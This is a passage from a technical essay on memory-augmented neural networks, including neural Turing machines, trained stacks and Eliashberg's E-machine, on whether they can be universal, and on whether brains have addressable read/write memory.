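Here p(j) is the degree to which row j was the last one written before this write. The first term removes old links to and from the row, and the second adds the new one. If the machine wrote to rows 5, 2 and 9 in that order, multiplying a read weighting on row 5 by L moves it to row 2, and multiplying again moves it to row 9. The machine can also follow the links in reverse. The table takes a lot of memory and computation because it has N² entries, or about 260,000 for 512 rows and a trillion for a million rows. Graves and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest few links per row worked as well and made the memory and computation needed nearly proportional to N.

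The main experiments used graphs, which are sets of labelled points and connections. The neural network was trained on random graphs and then tested, without retraining, on part of the London Underground map and on an invented family tree. For the map, it received 84 connections in random order, each specified by two stations and a line.

| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follow a seven-step route, given the start and the lines to take | 98.8% |
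| Find a shortest path of four steps | 55.3% |
| Name a relative four steps away in the family tree | 81.8% |

On the route task, the best LSTM tested reached only 37 per cent accuracy on the first and easiest lesson, after almost two million examples. The differentiable neural computer stored each connection in its own memory row. While it answered, one read head followed the links in L to fetch the instructions in order, and another used content matching to find the next station. Its shortest-path score overstates the network's ability, because the test let it choose only among connections that left the current station.

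They also used bAbI, a set of 20 types of simple question about short generated stories, such as where a football is after John has picked it up and moved. A single network trained on all 20 types had an average error of 3.8 per cent and failed two types, meaning it got more than 5 per cent of their questions wrong. The best earlier result was 7.5 per cent with six failures. The 3.8 per cent figure comes from the best of 20 training runs, which the researchers selected using separate validation data, so a typical run did worse.

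In a third experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains by reward instead of by correct answers, to teach the network to rearrange numbered blocks to meet a list of goals. They could predict the network's first move from the memory contents with 89 per cent accuracy as soon as it had stored a goal, many steps before it was allowed to act. Guessing from the frequency of each move was 17 per cent accurate.

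### Trained stacks

A Turing machine needs less than free access to every row, since two stacks are enough. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, trained a recurrent network to operate stacks of single numbers. At each step the controller gives probabilities to pushing and popping, and the new stack is a mixture of the two results:

new top = push × new value + pop × second value

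If push is 0.9, pop is 0.1, the new value is 0.5 and the second value is 0.3, the top becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48. The lower levels mix in the same way.

They trained on patterns such as a run of a's followed by equally many b's, with runs shorter than 20, and tested on runs of up to 60. A network with 40 units and ten stacks was right at every length on four of the five counting patterns. On the fifth, where the number of c's must equal the number of a's and b's combined, it was right at only 43 per cent of lengths. Rounding the push and pop probabilities to 0 or 1 during the test raised this to 100 per cent, so the network had learned the right operations and its errors came from fractional pushes and pops. For a run of a's followed by twice as many b's, one trained network used two stacks together. It emptied the first over the first half of the b's while adding to the second,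 then emptied the second to count the rest.

Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, objected that this kind of mixing compresses the stored information and so gives up the unlimited capacity of a real stack. Their stack gives each vector a strength, and pushing and popping change the strengths without altering any stored vector. Suppose the top vector has strength 0.6 and the one below it 0.9. A read takes a total strength of 1 from the top down, so it returns 0.6 of the top vector plus 0.4 of the next. A pop of 0.8 removes all 0.6 of the top vector's strength and 0.2 of the next one's, leaving the latter with 0.7. The stack gains a vector at every step, and the controller's weights do not depend on the stack's length.

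They built a queue in the same way, and a double-ended queue that allows pushing and popping at both ends. They trained each network on sequences of 8 to 64 symbols and tested it on sequences of 65 to 128. The table gives the share of test sequences that each network reproduced without error.

| Network | Copying | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Best LSTM without external memory | 1% | 4% |
| LSTM with a stack | 0% | 100% |
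| LSTM with a queue | 100% | 0% |
| LSTM with a double-ended queue | 100% | 100% |

A stack returns symbols in reverse order and a queue returns them in their original order, so each network solved the task that suited its memory. In theory, a single queue is enough for any computation, but the queue network did not learn the longer procedure it would need for reversal. The procedures that the networks learned depended heavily on which operations were built into their memory.

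### Pointers and hard addressing

Soft addressing involves every row at every step, so the computation per step grows with the size of the memory. Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever avoided this in 2015 with a hard head that visits one cell at a time. *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016) explains that access then takes constant time, but the memory is no longer differentiable, so Zaremba and Sutskever had to train the network by reinforcement learning. The network picks each move at random according to its current probabilities, and training makes the moves that led to good results more likely. This gives much less guidance than a gradient through the memory. A head with three possible moves per step can take about 5 × 10^47 paths over 100 steps, and the reward does not directly identify which move on a failed path was the mistake.

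*Neural Random-Access Machines* (2015), by Karol Kurach and colleagues, introduced a design closer to an ordinary computer, with registers and a set of built-in operations, which the controller combines. A memory cell can hold a pointer, which is the address of another cell, so the machine can follow a chain of cells scattered through the memory. *Lie Access Neural Turing Machine* (2016) reports that the machine learned simple algorithms that worked on longer inputs, and that once trained it could access memory in constant time. However, the controller runs for a fixed number of steps, whereas a universal machine must be able to run for as long as its program requires.

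### Programs in memory

In all these designs, the learned procedure is in the controller's weights and the memory holds only data. In *Neural Stored-Program Memory* (2020), Hung Le, Truyen Tran and Svetha Venkatesh added a second memory that holds several sets of weights, each with its own key. At every step, the controller blends these sets according to how well their keys match its query, then uses the blended weights to direct its heads. They called a neural Turing machine with this addition a neural universal Turing machine.

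The design does less than its name suggests. Its program memory holds a small, fixed number of weight sets learned in training, so one cannot simply supply a new program as input. Universality also does not require a separate program memory, because a plain neural Turing machine could keep programs in its ordinary memory rows if its controller implemented a small universal machine.

### Are these machines universal?

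As built, neural Turing machines and differentiable neural computers are finite automata because their memory has a fixed size. In the neural Turing machine's copying experiment, the memory had 128 rows of 20 numbers, or 81,920 bits at 32 bits per number. For this reason, *On the Tensor Representation and Algebraic Homomorphism of the Neural State Turing Machine* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023) concludes that neither machine is Turing-complete in its current form.

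A laptop's memory is finite too, so a better test is what happens when the memory grows. No trained weight in the addressing formulas depends on N, the number of memory rows. Graves and colleagues trained a differentiable neural computer with 256 rows and found that it could handle larger graphs when they added rows without retraining it. They suggest adding rows automatically whenever the memory is nearly full, which would make it unbounded in principle.

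Adding rows is not enough, though, because soft addressing gets worse as the memory grows. If β is 10, one row matches the key perfectly and all the others are unrelated to it, the matching row gets about half of the weighting in a memory of 22,000 rows, but only 2 per cent in a memory of a million. A controller with bounded outputs cannot keep raising β to compensate. A more basic limit is that rows of fixed width and precision can hold only finitely many different contents, so a long enough memory must contain duplicates, which content match cannot tell apart. An unbounded memory therefore needs relative movement, either along the rows or along the order of writes.

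Relative shifts also blur the weighting. If each shift puts 0.99 of the weighting in the right place and leaves 0.01 behind, only 37 per cent is on the right row after 100 shifts. Sharpening at every step can stop this error from building up. With γ = 2, it turns a split of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.9999 and 0.0001. But nothing sharpens the contents of the rows. A row that loses one ten-thousandth of its content whenever the head writes next to it retains 37 per cent after 10,000 such writes. For a computation of unlimited length, the machine must regularly restore its stored values as well as its focus.

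Stogin, Mali and Giles proved that a smooth network can do this, in *A provably stable neural network Turing machine with finite precision and time* (2024). Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, describe the design as Turing-complete, with a stack-based memory and neurons that multiply their inputs together. Mali and colleagues restate a lemma that shows how a smooth function can correct errors. It concerns values that should be exactly 0 or 1 but have drifted by less than some bound below one half. Passing such a value x through the steep curve

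1 / (1 + exp(−H (x − 1/2)))

pushes it back towards 0 or 1. With H = 20, a value that has slipped from 1 to 0.8 returns to 0.998, and one that has risen from 0 to 0.2 falls to 0.002. Digital circuits stay reliable over billions of steps for much the same reason. In the stack that Siegelmann and Sontag stored in a single number, by contrast, every pop multiplies the error by four.

The lemma is consistent with the results on noise, because Gaussian noise will eventually exceed any fixed bound. The counting argument still applies, so the stacks must be able to grow without limit. The proof does not show that gradient descent will find the required weights.

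### Why training fails

A controller has to use its memory before it can learn to use it well. Grefenstette and colleagues found that whether their stack learned the task depended on the random starting weights. They traced the failures to controllers that began by popping more than they pushed. Such a controller removes each vector one step after storing it, so later reads never depend on that vector, and the gradient carries almost no information about whether storing it was useful. They fixed this by giving the controller a slight initial bias of −1 against popping. Every starting point they tried then succeeded on short copying tasks.

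Several programmers who rebuilt the neural Turing machine also reported that training sometimes failed with "not a number" errors. Faria and Candido Junior attribute these to the sharpening step. If the weighting is spread evenly over 128 rows and γ is 25, each share becomes about 10^−53, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the machine then divides zero by zero. Earlier programmers had limited the controller's outputs to an arbitrary range. Faria and Candido Junior instead do the calculation with logarithms, which gives the same result in theory but keeps the tiny numbers from rounding to zero.

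Even with this repair, success depends on luck. Ten neural Turing machines were trained on each of six tasks, such as binary addition and reversing a string, with inputs of up to 40 symbols. On every task, at least one of the ten was perfect on inputs of 41 to 120 symbols, with extra memory rows added for the test. But only 35 per cent of runs were perfect. Average accuracy was 97 per cent, so the rest were often close, but a long computation needs a controller that follows the right rule every time.

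Researchers have several ways to make training more likely to succeed. Joulin and Mikolov restarted training from new random weights and kept the best result. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) reports that, when neural random-access machines were trained on a pointer-following task, adding random noise to the gradients made training succeed from over ten times as many starting points. Graves and colleagues found it essential to begin with easy problems and move on only when the network had mastered them, except on the bAbI questions. On some tasks they had to keep mixing in earlier problems, because the network otherwise got worse at them.

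### Trained memories in 2025 and 2026

Slowness has held these machines back as much as unreliability. The rows a neural Turing machine reads at one step affect which rows it reads at the next, so it must process 65,536 symbols in 65,536 successive steps. Modern hardware is fast mainly because it does many calculations at once, so the architectures behind today's language models suit it far better.

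Faria and Candido Junior therefore simplified the design by removing the content match and making each head's movement depend only on the current input. The machine can then calculate all the movements in advance and combine them in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which takes 16 rounds for 65,536 symbols. This made it 3.6 to 18.5 times as fast as the standard machine, with the largest gains on the longest inputs. It solved all six tasks, and 55 per cent of its runs were perfect, although its failures were more severe.

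The simplified controller has no internal state, so the machine keeps its state in its own output. To check whether a string has an odd number of a's, it writes the running answer after every symbol and reads back the most recent answer. The training examples must therefore include these intermediate steps. The speed advantage disappears when the machine generates its own output, because it must produce one symbol at a time.

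Faria and Candido Junior point to a more compact form of read/write memory in Titans and the DeltaNet family, recent sequence models that update their memory by small gradient steps as they read. In DeltaNet the memory is a matrix. To store a value under a key, the model looks up what the matrix currently returns for that key and corrects the difference from the new value, which amounts to erasing and adding in one operation. Training can process many positions at once. But the matrix has a fixed size, so the memory is finite at fixed precision, and it can't be extended simply by adding rows.

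*Modular Neural Computer* (2026) combines an external memory with neural modules that its designers specify by formula instead of training. This guarantees exact execution but makes the system less general. *Neurons Are All You Need* (2026) criticises the neural Turing machine for sending everything through one controller, for spreading attention over all N rows at every step, and for using its memory only as a temporary scratchpad. The computation needed to address every row is an obstacle to a large memory. But every Turing machine has a single controller and uses its tape as a scratchpad, and neither feature limits what it can compute.

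## Can a network learn to imitate a read/write memory and then compute without it?

A neural Turing machine cannot work without its table of rows. In Eliashberg's proposal, a learning system also starts with an external memory, a tape, but later computes without it. While one part of the system computes on the tape, another part learns how the tape responds. Once the second part can predict what the tape would show after any series of writes, the tape can be removed.

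### The robot and its tape

In the 2002 paper, Eliashberg presents EROBOT, a program that simulates a robot with an eye, a hand and an organ of speech. The eye sees one square of the tape, the hand writes in the same square, and both move together, one square at a time. The robot's brain has two associative systems. Each stores input-output pairs and, given a new input, returns the output whose paired input matches best.

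- The motor system controls the robot. Its input is the symbol in the scanned square together with the symbol that the robot has just spoken. Its output is the symbol to write, the next move and the next symbol to speak.
- The sensory system predicts what the eye will see. Its input is the position of the eye together with the symbol that the hand writes.

A teacher trains the motor system by operating the robot's hand, eye and speech directly while the tape holds an example. Three short expressions are enough for the twelve-rule parentheses checker, because a lone opening parenthesis, a lone closing one and a matched pair together use every rule at least once. The motor system records each rule as it occurs, and the robot can then check any expression on the tape.

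The sensory system learns while the robot works. A simple program moves along ten squares and rewrites the symbol in each. The user runs it once for each of the checker's six symbols, which gives the sensory system 60 associations, one for each pair of square and symbol. The robot then scans a new expression with its eye open. When the eye closes, a switch sends the motor system the sensory system's predictions instead of the eye's signal, and the robot checks the expression without seeing it. In one demonstration, the motor system has a fourth output that opens and closes the eye, and the robot alternates several times between the real and the imagined tape during a single computation.

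Even when the eye is closed, the robot's brain relies on the simulated body to keep track of which square the eye is on. The body adds or subtracts one at each move and supplies the resulting number to the sensory system. This hardly matters with ten squares, but on an unlimited tape the body would have to supply an unlimited counter.

### Why the robot talks to itself

The motor system is a lookup table with no memory of earlier steps, but a Turing machine's controller needs internal states. The parentheses checker, for example, must pass over an opening parenthesis when moving right and cross it out when moving left, although the robot sees the same symbol both times. The robot speaks a different symbol during each kind of search and hears it one step later, so the table can have a separate entry for each case.

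A lookup table whose output comes back as input one step later can imitate any finite automaton, because the returning symbol can represent any of the automaton's states. The symbol can be speech or any other output that the robot can perceive and that does not interfere with the task.

However, the teacher must supply the spoken symbols along with the movements, so the robot does not work out which states an algorithm needs. Three examples are enough because every demonstrated step reveals one complete rule of the controller. A learner that saw only the writing and the movements would have a much harder problem.

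### A memory with two addresses and two symbols

The 2009 paper replaces the tape with a screen and keyboard, and precisely defines the memory that the sensory system has to imitate. Eliashberg calls this memory a generalised RAM, after a computer's random-access memory. It has n addresses and m data symbols, and at each step it receives an address and either a data symbol or nothing.

- If a symbol arrives, the memory stores it at that address and also outputs it.
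- If nothing arrives, the memory outputs the symbol that it holds at that address.

The addresses are only names. They can be the same or different, but they have no order.

In a memory with addresses 1 and 2 and symbols a and b, four rules describe every possible write: (1, a) → a, (1, b) → b, (2, a) → a and (2, b) → b. Eliashberg calls these rules fixed because their outputs never change. The two rules for reading are variable, since the right output depends on the latest write to the address. If the writes are random, a read of address 1 returns a and b equally often. A learner that only counts how often each output occurs can therefore do no better than guess the result of a read, even though the memory is deterministic.

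Larger memories work the same way. A chessboard has 64 addresses and 13 symbols, twelve for the pieces and one for an empty square, so it needs 832 fixed rules and 64 variable ones.

### How the E-machine works

Eliashberg's sensory system is a primitive E-machine, where E stands for excitation. In the neural version, each recorded rule has its own neuron, with the rule's input in the incoming weights and its output in the outgoing weights. Each rule also has a level of residual excitation, e, which rises when an input matches the rule and then fades. The 2009 machine goes through this cycle at every step:

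1. It counts how many symbols of the current input match each rule. For an address and a data symbol, this similarity s is 0, 1 or 2.
2. It adjusts the similarity for excitation, which gives each rule the score s × (1 + a × e). The constant a is below 0.5.
3. The rule with the highest score wins. Ties are random. In a network, neurons that inhibit one another can make this choice.
4. The machine outputs the winning rule's stored output.
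5. Each rule's excitation changes. If s is greater than e, then e rises to s. Otherwise the machine multiplies e by a constant c, slightly below 1.
6. During training, the machine also copies the current input and the correct output into an unused location, and sets the excitation there as if the new rule had just matched in full.

For example, suppose the machine has recorded the four fixed rules, all excitation has faded to 0, a is 0.4, and c is 0.9. The table gives each rule's excitation at the start of each step.

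| Step | (1, a) | (1, b) | (2, a) | (2, b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write b at address 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b |
| Write a at address 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | a |
| Read address 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2 | 0.90 | b |
| Write a at address 1 | 1 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 0.81 | a |
| Read address 1 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 0.73 | a |
| Read address 2 | 1.80 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 0.66 | a |

At the first read, both rules for address 1 match one symbol, and the rules for address 2 match none. The scores are 1 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 1.36 for (1, a) and 1 + 0.4 × 1.80 = 1.72 for (1, b), so the output is b. After the robot writes the symbol a at the same address, the scores at the next read are 1.80 for (1, a) and 1.58 for (1, b), so the output is a. The current content of an address is the symbol in whichever of its rules has the most excitation, so a write can change the content without moving or changing any stored symbol.

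The limit on a keeps writes correct. A rule that matches both symbols scores at least 2, while a rule that matches only one scores at most 1 + 2a, because excitation never exceeds 2. If a is below 0.5, the rule with one match always scores lower, so recency can decide a read without ever overriding a write.

This counts as an emulated memory here because the read/write behaviour comes from the network's own changing state. With ten squares and six symbols, just 60 rules can represent 6^10 different tapes, or about 60 million.

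### How long a written value lasts

Only a full match can raise excitation above 1, so a value above 1 reliably marks a write, but a partial match can also produce a value of 1 or less. Suppose the robot writes a at address 2 and then works on address 1. With c at 0.9, the excitation of (2, a) falls to 0.96 seven steps after its peak. If the robot now writes b at address 1, the symbol b partly matches the rule (2, b) and can raise that rule's excitation to 1. The next read of address 2 then returns b, even though the robot wrote a there.

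Eliashberg expresses the decay as a time constant τ, with c = 1 − 1/τ. A value is safe for

ln 2 / −ln(1 − 1/τ)

steps, which is slightly less than 0.69τ. (The 2009 paper puts it slightly above 0.69τ, but the inequality runs the other way.) With τ at 50, this comes to 34 steps. Reading a value does not renew it in this version, so the robot has to write it again before it fades.

In the 2002 program, only the winning rule returns to full excitation, including after a read, and all the others decay at the same rate. The latest rule for a square would therefore stay ahead forever in exact arithmetic, but its lead shrinks by 2 per cent a step at the program's setting of τ = 50. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would lose the difference after at most about 1,800 steps without a visit to that square, and noise in a physical network could erase it much sooner. Like Siegelmann and Sontag's stack, this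 memory depends on small differences between numbers.

### Four theorems

The 2009 paper proves two limits on learning systems and two results about the E-machine.

The first theorem shows that a learner whose answer depends only on the last w inputs cannot correctly imitate a read/write memory, however large w is. Suppose the input sequence writes a at address 1, spends the next w − 1 steps on address 2, then reads address 1. The original write is no longer among the last w inputs, so the learner would give the same answer if the first symbol had been b, and it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

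According to the second theorem, a learner also fails if it loses the order of events. Writing a and then b at address 1 should leave b there, while the opposite order should leave a, so a learner that responds identically to both sequences must get at least one wrong.

The third theorem shows that a primitive E-machine can learn to imitate a generalised RAM from a demonstration of at least n × m steps that includes every fixed rule. The proof assumes that τ is large enough that no written value fades during training or the test. For the chessboard, with 832 training steps and 1,000 test steps, τ would have to be about 2,640, and larger still for a longer test.

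The fourth theorem, on the motor system, states that an E-machine with modulation switched off can learn any finite table that maps each pair of input symbols to three output symbols. A rule scores 2 if it matches both inputs and 1 if it matches only one, so the machine always selects the right entry. Together with the delayed speech, this is enough to implement the controller of any Turing machine. Thirty recorded rules would hold the table of the 15-state universal machine, and the robot would then be universal if it had a real tape of unlimited length.

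Without the tape, the robot is a finite automaton. To imagine one more square, the sensory system needs a new rule for every symbol. Adding neurons of the same kind could provide these rules, much as Chung and Siegelmann's modules grow. The decay is harder to overcome. At τ = 50 in the 2009 version, the robot could keep only about 35 squares reliable even if it did nothing but rewrite them in turn. A longer tape needs slower decay as well as more neurons, so the theorems describe a series of machines with ever larger time constants, none of which is universal by itself.

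### Choosing a program by excitation

Excitation can also select a program. In another experiment in the 2009 paper, Eliashberg gives the motor system its own residual excitation and has it record every possible rule for a logical function of two binary inputs. The four input combinations, with two possible answers each, make eight rules. Each rule has a spoken name. When the experimenter says the names of four rules, one for each combination, those rules gain excitation and the robot computes the function they define. The same eight rules can produce all 16 functions without further recording.

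For ten inputs, 2,048 rules cover 2^1024 functions, but the experimenter has to name 1,024 rules to select one function. The whole program is therefore supplied as input, as it is in a universal machine. The excitation of the selected rules also fades. Eliashberg suggests that the robot could hear its own answers and use them to re-excite the rules that produced them.

### Do the theorems rule out gradient descent?

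The proofs of the first two theorems apply to systems that, while in use, forget everything outside a fixed window or lose the order of events. They do not depend on how a system was trained, so they do not support Eliashberg's much stronger conclusion that no system trained by gradient descent or statistical optimisation can learn to imitate a generalised RAM, even one with two addresses and two symbols. A recurrent network can train on short sequences and still carry information indefinitely when it runs, because its state persists from one step to the next.

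The first theorem blurs this distinction by referring to the length of the samples a learner takes into account. The E-machine learns from one input and output at a time. The theorem does not apply to it because its excitation persists during use, and a recurrent network can be exempt for the same reason.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) came close to a direct test in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. They gave networks strings of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read back the last bit written. They trained an LSTM by gradient descent on strings of 512 symbols in which about 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore". In all 100 training runs, the trained LSTM answered every read correctly, even on test strings with 98 per cent or only 10 per cent "ignore" instructions. The first theorem implies that, on the 98 per cent strings, a predictor with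 a window much shorter than 50 would have to guess most of the time.

A generalised RAM with two addresses and two symbols consists of two one-bit memories side by side, because operations on one address don't affect the other. Liu and colleagues trained networks on only one such memory, but the LSTM that learned it kept a value across long gaps and respected the order of writes. Neither theorem gives a reason why a second bit should be impossible.

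Other networks have learned to look things up by address. *Rotational Unit of Memory* (2017) introduced a recurrent network of the same name and reports that, with 50 hidden units and no external memory, it learned to answer queries about sequences of length 50. For example, the correct answer to the query d after the sequence a1s2d3f4g5 is 3. An LSTM of the same size failed. The task tests lookup but not overwriting. The neural Turing machines of Graves and colleagues also learned to write and read by gradient descent, but they had a built-in external memory.

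In the 2009 paper, Eliashberg describes imitating a RAM as a harder test for neural theories of learning than the XOR problem. XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and a network with a single layer of trained neurons cannot compute it. The comparison is apt, but it weakens the larger claim, because XOR ruled out only single-layer networks, and the RAM problem likewise rules out learners with a fixed window but not those with a persistent state.

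### How much does the E-machine learn?

The E-machine learns by recording everything. Eliashberg defends this as "dumb" learning combined with smart interpretation. He argues that no fixed learning procedure can determine in advance which details will matter later, and that no later processing can recover a discarded detail. This is a good reason to be careful about what a learner discards, but it doesn't show that a learner must keep everything. To imitate a RAM, a learner only needs to remember the latest symbol at each address, and the E-machine's own excitation lets older writes fade.

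A drawback of recording is that the machine cannot apply what it has learned to a combination it has never seen. Suppose it has recorded every rule for squares 1 to 9 but only (10, b) for square 10, and that recording is now off. If the robot writes a in square 10, no rule matches in full. When the robot reads the square, the only rule with that address is (10, b), so the machine answers b instead of a. A person who understood what a square was would not need to practice every symbol in every square.

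In *Concept of E-machine*, Eliashberg distinguishes implementing a read/write memory, which is trivial for a neural network, from learning to simulate one, which is not. The E-machine falls between the two. Its designer built in the preference for the most recent matching rule, and this preference makes it behave like a memory. Training supplies the names of the addresses and symbols. The same machine could not learn to imitate a write-once memory, which keeps the first symbol it receives, because a later write always leaves its own rule with the most excitation.

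Eliashberg accepts that the sensory system has built-in information about the outside world, and argues that human learners also expect the world to have certain properties. That is a reasonable hypothesis about people, but the built-in information means that the third theorem is about a learner prepared for one kind of environment. An LSTM, by contrast, can learn the one-bit memory without a built-in rule that a read returns the most recent write.

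### Andreae's learning machines

John Andreae and colleagues in New Zealand had built machines with several of the same features by 1981. MacDonald's *Connecting to the Past* describes them as sets of rules that predict the next action from recent events, and shows that simple three-layer networks can do the same. A predictor that sees only the last k characters cannot tell b followed by a long run of a's from an unbroken run of a's, which is the problem behind Eliashberg's first theorem. Andreae's machines overcame it with "auxiliary actions", which are outputs that return as inputs and serve as states. MacDonald calls speech an obvious candidate for these actions.

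One of these machines, from 1976, learned the controller of a Turing machine and used a memory in the outside world. Another, from 1981, held both the memory and a counter for the current position inside the system. Eliashberg's robot gets that position from its body. In the 1981 machine, each memory cell was a rule with the address as its condition and the stored symbol as its action, and the machine wrote a new symbol by relearning the rule. In the E-machine, a write leaves the competing rules unchanged and changes only their excitation. Relearning needs just one rule per address and the stored symbols do not fade, but the machine must be able to change its long-term memory at every step.

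Andreae's machines came before Eliashberg's 2002 and 2009 papers, though Eliashberg dates the theory behind the robot to a 1979 manuscript. MacDonald also identified a difficulty that applies to both designs. The training examples may not include the auxiliary actions, and it might be hard for a network to produce them without examples.

### The E-machine and attention

The E-machine's lookup closely resembles attention, the operation by which transformers retrieve information from earlier parts of a text. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, describe a general form of memory that covers both. It stores pairs of a key, used to find an item, and a value, which is the content to retrieve. Given a query q, the memory returns

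v = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, with α = σ(S(K, q))

where K is the set of keys, S measures how well each key matches the query, and σ turns the matches into weights. In the E-machine, the input half of a rule is the key, the output half is the value and the current input is the query. S is the number of matching symbols, adjusted for excitation, and σ gives the entire weight to the best match.

Standard attention compares vectors instead of counting matching symbols, and its σ is the softmax function, which gives every item some weight. This weighting matters when only recency separates the matching rules. At the second read in the worked example, the scores were 1.80 and 1.58 for the two rules at address 1, and 0 for the others. A softmax of these scores would put only 55 per cent of the weight on rules that output a. To give a clear answer, the differences between the scores would have to be magnified first.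 Gershman and colleagues note that picking the maximum is ideal without noise, but that small disturbances can then cause large errors.

In experiments by Liu and colleagues, transformers made occasional errors when retrieving from the one-bit memory, even after 20 times as much training as the LSTM. One likely cause is that a longer text dilutes attention, just as a larger memory dilutes a neural Turing machine's content match. Methods that sharpened the attention cut the errors by a factor of ten but did not eliminate them.

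The two designs also differ in how they handle a write. In a transformer, each new symbol adds another key and value, so an overwritten symbol remains in the text and the network must learn to use the later one. The E-machine keeps the same pairs and changes only their excitation. However, transformers learn how to turn their inputs into keys, queries and values, so they can apply what they learn about one input to similar ones, while the E-machine can only compare the symbols as they arrive.

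## Does the brain have the memory that universality needs?

A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program. Anyone who can look up an entry in a table, compare symbols and write them down can do whatever the 15-state universal machine does. The table can be on the paper too, so the person doesn't have to memorise it. If a problem needs more paper, adding blank sheets is enough, so the person and the paper together pass the same test as a laptop.

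A person who follows a universal machine's table of rules on paper shows that neurons can serve as the machine's controller. Neurons can also learn this role, since nobody is born knowing how to follow a table of rules. But the example shows little about the brain's own memory, because the paper serves as the tape.

### Taking the paper away

Without paper, people can hold only a few items in mind at once. George Miller estimated in 1956 that most people can hold about seven, and Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four when they cannot rehearse or group the items.

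Eliashberg's case for a universal brain rests on people who calculate on an imagined abacus, but these people seem to have much the same limit. Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who had learned the technique, and concluded in 2012 that the children stored the abacus in visual working memory as separate columns, with a limit of about three or four. Each column holds one decimal digit, so four columns have 10,000 possible settings, or about 13 bits.

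Expertise can stretch working memory, but mostly for familiar material. William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that a chess master remembered positions from real games far better than a beginner did, but lost almost all of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. A Turing machine's tape must hold any string of symbols equally well, however unfamiliar.

Long-term memory is far larger than working memory. A brain without paper might still do long computations if it could use long-term memory as a tape, which would require writing to it quickly, finding the right entry again and overwriting it.

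### Gallistel and King's argument

In *Memory and the Computational Brain*, Gallistel and King (2009) argued that brains must have a memory of this kind. According to *Is addressable memory required for spatial cognition* (Nagle, Stevensen and Ball, 2021), the book's central claim is that human and animal cognition depends on a read/write memory that is addressable and symbolic. In an addressable memory, a signal can specify where to find an item.

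Much of the evidence comes from animals. Western scrub jays hide thousands of pieces of food and find them again. If a jay hides some food and later learns that the food is perishable, it avoids digging it up. The jay must therefore combine new information with its earlier memories.

In *The physical basis of memory*, Gallistel (2021) discusses desert ants, which track their position by adding up their steps. Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. Its running total is (30, 40), and reversing both signs gives the way home, 50 metres in a straight line. If the ant has found food, it also needs to remember where. According to Gallistel, it copies the total to another place in memory, because the running total changes on the way home.

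Gallistel argues that associations cannot provide this kind of memory. An association links two things more or less strongly, but it doesn't specify how they are related. Someone who knows only that two names are associated cannot tell whether they belong to neighbouring towns or a divorced couple. An animal that stores a distance, by contrast, can later use it in calculations that were unforeseen at the time.

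The ant is good evidence for read/write memory but not for universality. It only has to store a few numbers of limited size, which a finite automaton can do. The jay has to store thousands of entries, but the number is still fixed. Gallistel and King's examples suggest that brains have something like a computer's memory, but they don't show that this memory could grow with the size of the problem.

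### Are synapses the wrong place to look?

Most neuroscientists believe that the brain stores memories in its synapses, the connections between neurons. *What is memory?*, a 2016 collection of articles, reports a "clear consensus" on this. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (Gershman, 2022) reviews several problems with that view.

One problem is timing. In standard experiments, a synapse changes strength only if the two neurons fire within about 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other. Yet a rat that drinks a saccharin solution and falls ill 12 hours later can learn to avoid saccharin from that single experience. Slower chemical signals might bridge gaps of seconds, and there is some evidence of a trace that lasts up to three hours. But Gershman doubts that such a trace could explain why the rat blames the taste and not everything else it experienced in the meantime.

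Animals also seem to remember how long things take. In one experiment, an outcome came five seconds after a first cue ended. The animals then learned that a second cue followed the first, and they responded more strongly to the second cue, although it had never appeared with the outcome. This would make sense if they had stored the interval and worked out that the second cue came closer to the outcome. A synapse's strength may depend on an interval, but other neurons cannot recover the interval from that strength.

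There is also strong evidence that synapses matter for memory. Researchers have created a fear memory in an animal, switched it off and brought it back by strengthening and weakening synapses in the amygdala. Gershman replies that such experiments do not separate storing a memory from expressing it. If the memory were stored inside the cell but needed the synapse to affect behaviour, changing the synapse would have the same result.

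### Does the brain need a computer's memory?

Some philosophers reject the comparison with computers. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a review of Gallistel and King's book, objects that most cognitive neuroscientists already accept that the brain represents facts, and that nobody has shown the mechanisms they propose to be too weak. Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that neural computation is not digital, so theories of thought should not assume the architecture of a digital computer. That may be right about how brains usually work, but people can also follow digital procedures, such as long division, and must keep the intermediate results somewhere.

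The brain might hold this memory in ongoing activity. Neurons that excite each other in a loop can keep firing after a stimulus has gone, and Gallistel and King discuss such loops as a read/write mechanism. The activity can start and stop quickly, but each stored item needs its own active group of neurons for as long as it is in memory. That might suit the few items in working memory, but remembering thousands of hiding places this way would use a lot of energy. Gallistel expects long-term memory to use little or no energy while it is only storing information.

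Synapses that change quickly would avoid this problem, because a connection keeps its strength when the neurons stop firing. Katz, Davis and colleagues used this idea to build a neural network that runs ordinary computer programs (*A programmable neural virtual machine based on a fast store-erase learning rule*, 2019).

### A neural network that runs stored programs

The network emulates a computer with a Harvard architecture, which keeps programs and data in separate memories. Its neurons form groups called regions. Some regions are registers, each holding one symbol as a pattern of positive and negative activity. One region holds the program's current line number, and others hold the position of a read/write head. Every line number and memory address has its own pattern.

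The network stores the contents of both memories in its connections. To store the symbol b at address 5, the network changes the connections from an address region to a register so that the pattern for 5 produces the pattern for b. To read the address, it lets activity flow along those connections. In the same way, the pattern for line 12 produces the patterns for the instruction on line 12. The head moves when fixed connections turn the current address pattern into the next or previous one.

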